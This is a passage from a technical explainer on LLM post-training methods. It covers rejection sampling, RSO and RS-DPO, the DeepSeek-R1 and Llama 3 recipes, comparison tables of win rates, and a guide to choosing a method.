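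Fresh samples matter because training on correct answers is equivalent to penalizing wrong ones only when the responses come from the current model. Preference datasets are usually fixed, and their responses often come from other models.

Finally, the model has to produce a correct answer before anyone can select it. With four attempts per problem, a model with a 30% chance of solving each problem will solve about 76% of them at least once, while a model with a 1% chance will solve only about 4%. The models in these experiments already produced correct answers fairly often. Chaudhry's starting model solved 98% of a sample of test problems at least once in 64 attempts. None of the training methods raised that figure, and they mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The responses people prefer may be much rarer under the reference model, and Tajwar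 and colleagues found that methods without a negative gradient did worst in that condition.

### Selection as one stage of a larger recipe

Developers often use selection to move what one model has learned into another. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1. An earlier version, trained with reinforcement learning alone, reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages that kept the reasoning and fixed the writing:

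1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a reward for staying in one language.
3. Rejection sampling from the resulting model, followed by SFT on the selected responses and on general data.
4. More reinforcement learning, for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the third stage used about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and 200,000 samples from other tasks, such as writing and role-play. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) says this stage restarted from the base model rather than the model that had produced the samples. The student was therefore much weaker than its teacher, so the limits on a model learning from its own samples didn't apply.

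*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) still uses this pattern to train a model for agents that act in the physical world. It puts rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning and restarts from the pretrained model. Responses must pass the same check that supplied the reward, and the developers favour questions on which repeated attempts agree, since a single correct answer may be a lucky guess. About a million examples remained after this filtering. The developers describe reinforcement learning as a resource-intensive way to scale reasoning, and sampling from a model that has already learned takes fewer resources.

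Llama 3's training used a reward model to select outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the samples usually came from the best model of the previous round, but sometimes from the best one for a particular skill. In later rounds, system prompts steered the samples towards a suitable tone and format before selection. In each round, SFT trained the model to imitate the good examples selected, and DPO then trained it on comparisons between good and bad ones.

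### Turning the losers into pairs

A developer who has already generated and scored 16 responses can use more than the best one. RSO and RS-DPO turn such samples into preference pairs and train on them with a direct preference loss.

RSO, short for statistical rejection sampling optimization, is the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in their follow-up to SLiC-HF. The SFT model writes 64 responses to each prompt, and the program accepts each with probability

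exp((r − highest r among the remaining candidates) / β)

until it has eight. At β = 0.5, the setting they used, the program always accepts the best candidate and accepts one that scores a point lower 13.5% of the time. As β approaches zero, only the top scorers survive, as in best-of-n sampling. With enough candidates, the accepted responses follow the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, so the training pairs resemble the text that the finished model should write. A ranking model then labels the pairs.

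Google's PaLM 2 compared the results with the texts used for SFT:

| Training, 770-million-parameter T5 | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best sample, one round | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO's loss on pairs of ordinary samples | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| RSO with DPO's loss | 71.9% | 41.0% |

RSO beat DPO by 4 points on summaries and 17 on dialogue, and it beat SFT on winners by 18 and 16. On dialogue, nearly all of the gain over DPO came from labelling the model's own samples, and RSO's special acceptance rule added little. The rule made more difference to human raters. When they chose among RSO, DPO and the method that used ordinary samples, they picked RSO's summaries 48% of the time, DPO's 21% and the ordinary-sample method's 10%. For dialogue, they picked RSO 31% of the time, DPO 15% and the ordinary-sample method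 22%.

RS-DPO uses a simpler filter. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, had a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 16 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept every pair whose scores differed by enough. Their threshold of 0.85 on the logistic function of the difference requires a gap of about 1.7 points. They used prompts from Anthropic's dialogues and from WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers, and measured win rates on 300 AlpacaEval questions:

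| Training | Anthropic prompts | WebGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model (starting point) | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| SFT on the best of 16 | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 65.3% | 65.6% |
| PPO | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| RS-DPO | 74.2% | 74.9% |

With standard errors of about 2.6 points, a gap of roughly 7 is significant. RS-DPO clearly beat plain DPO on both sets of prompts, but it clearly beat SFT on winners on Anthropic's prompts and not on WebGPT's. Its lead over PPO could be due to chance, and the PPO runs used compressed models to fit into memory. RS-DPO also had an advantage over plain DPO because its reward model was trained on several other preference datasets. When the reward model was trained only on WebGPT, RS-DPO's lead over DPO on WebGPT prompts shrank from 9.4 to 6.8 points.

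Lowering the threshold gives more pairs but less certain labels. On WebGPT prompts, lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 doubled the number of pairs and cut the win rate to 67.6%. But when the labels are reliable, pairs that are hard to tell apart can be the most useful. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), Hamdan and Yuret trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models learned more from plausible wrong answers than from obviously wrong ones. Training on correct answers alone hardly reduced the likelihood of the plausible wrong answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write convincing but wrong reasoning.

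### Choosing a method

RAFT saves little compute over GRPO, because neither needs a value model and both spend much of their time generating text. Sampling only once saves much more, but fine-tuning on such samples did much worse than GRPO on the counting problems. A developer who can already generate fresh samples and check them loses little by training on the wrong answers too.

| Situation | Method the evidence favours |
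|---|---|
| Reliable checker, fresh samples, correct answers fairly common | RAFT for a simple first version, GRPO or NFT for the last few points |
| The same, but users will draw many attempts per problem | Reinforcement learning with extra weight on wrong answers |
| Reliable checker, but correct answers very rare | SFT on a stronger model's correct answers first, then reinforcement learning |
| Checker whose failures are reliable but whose passes are not | Penalizing failures without rewarding passes, though the evidence is still thin |
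| Noisy preference pairs and no budget for sampling | DPO |
| Noisy preference pairs, a good reward model and one round of sampling | RSO or RS-DPO |
| Noisy preference pairs and ample compute | Online DPO or well-tuned PPO |
| A much better model to copy | SFT on its selected responses, followed by DPO or reinforcement learning |
| A rare fault that a classifier can recognize, and control over pretraining | Quality tokens in the pretraining text |
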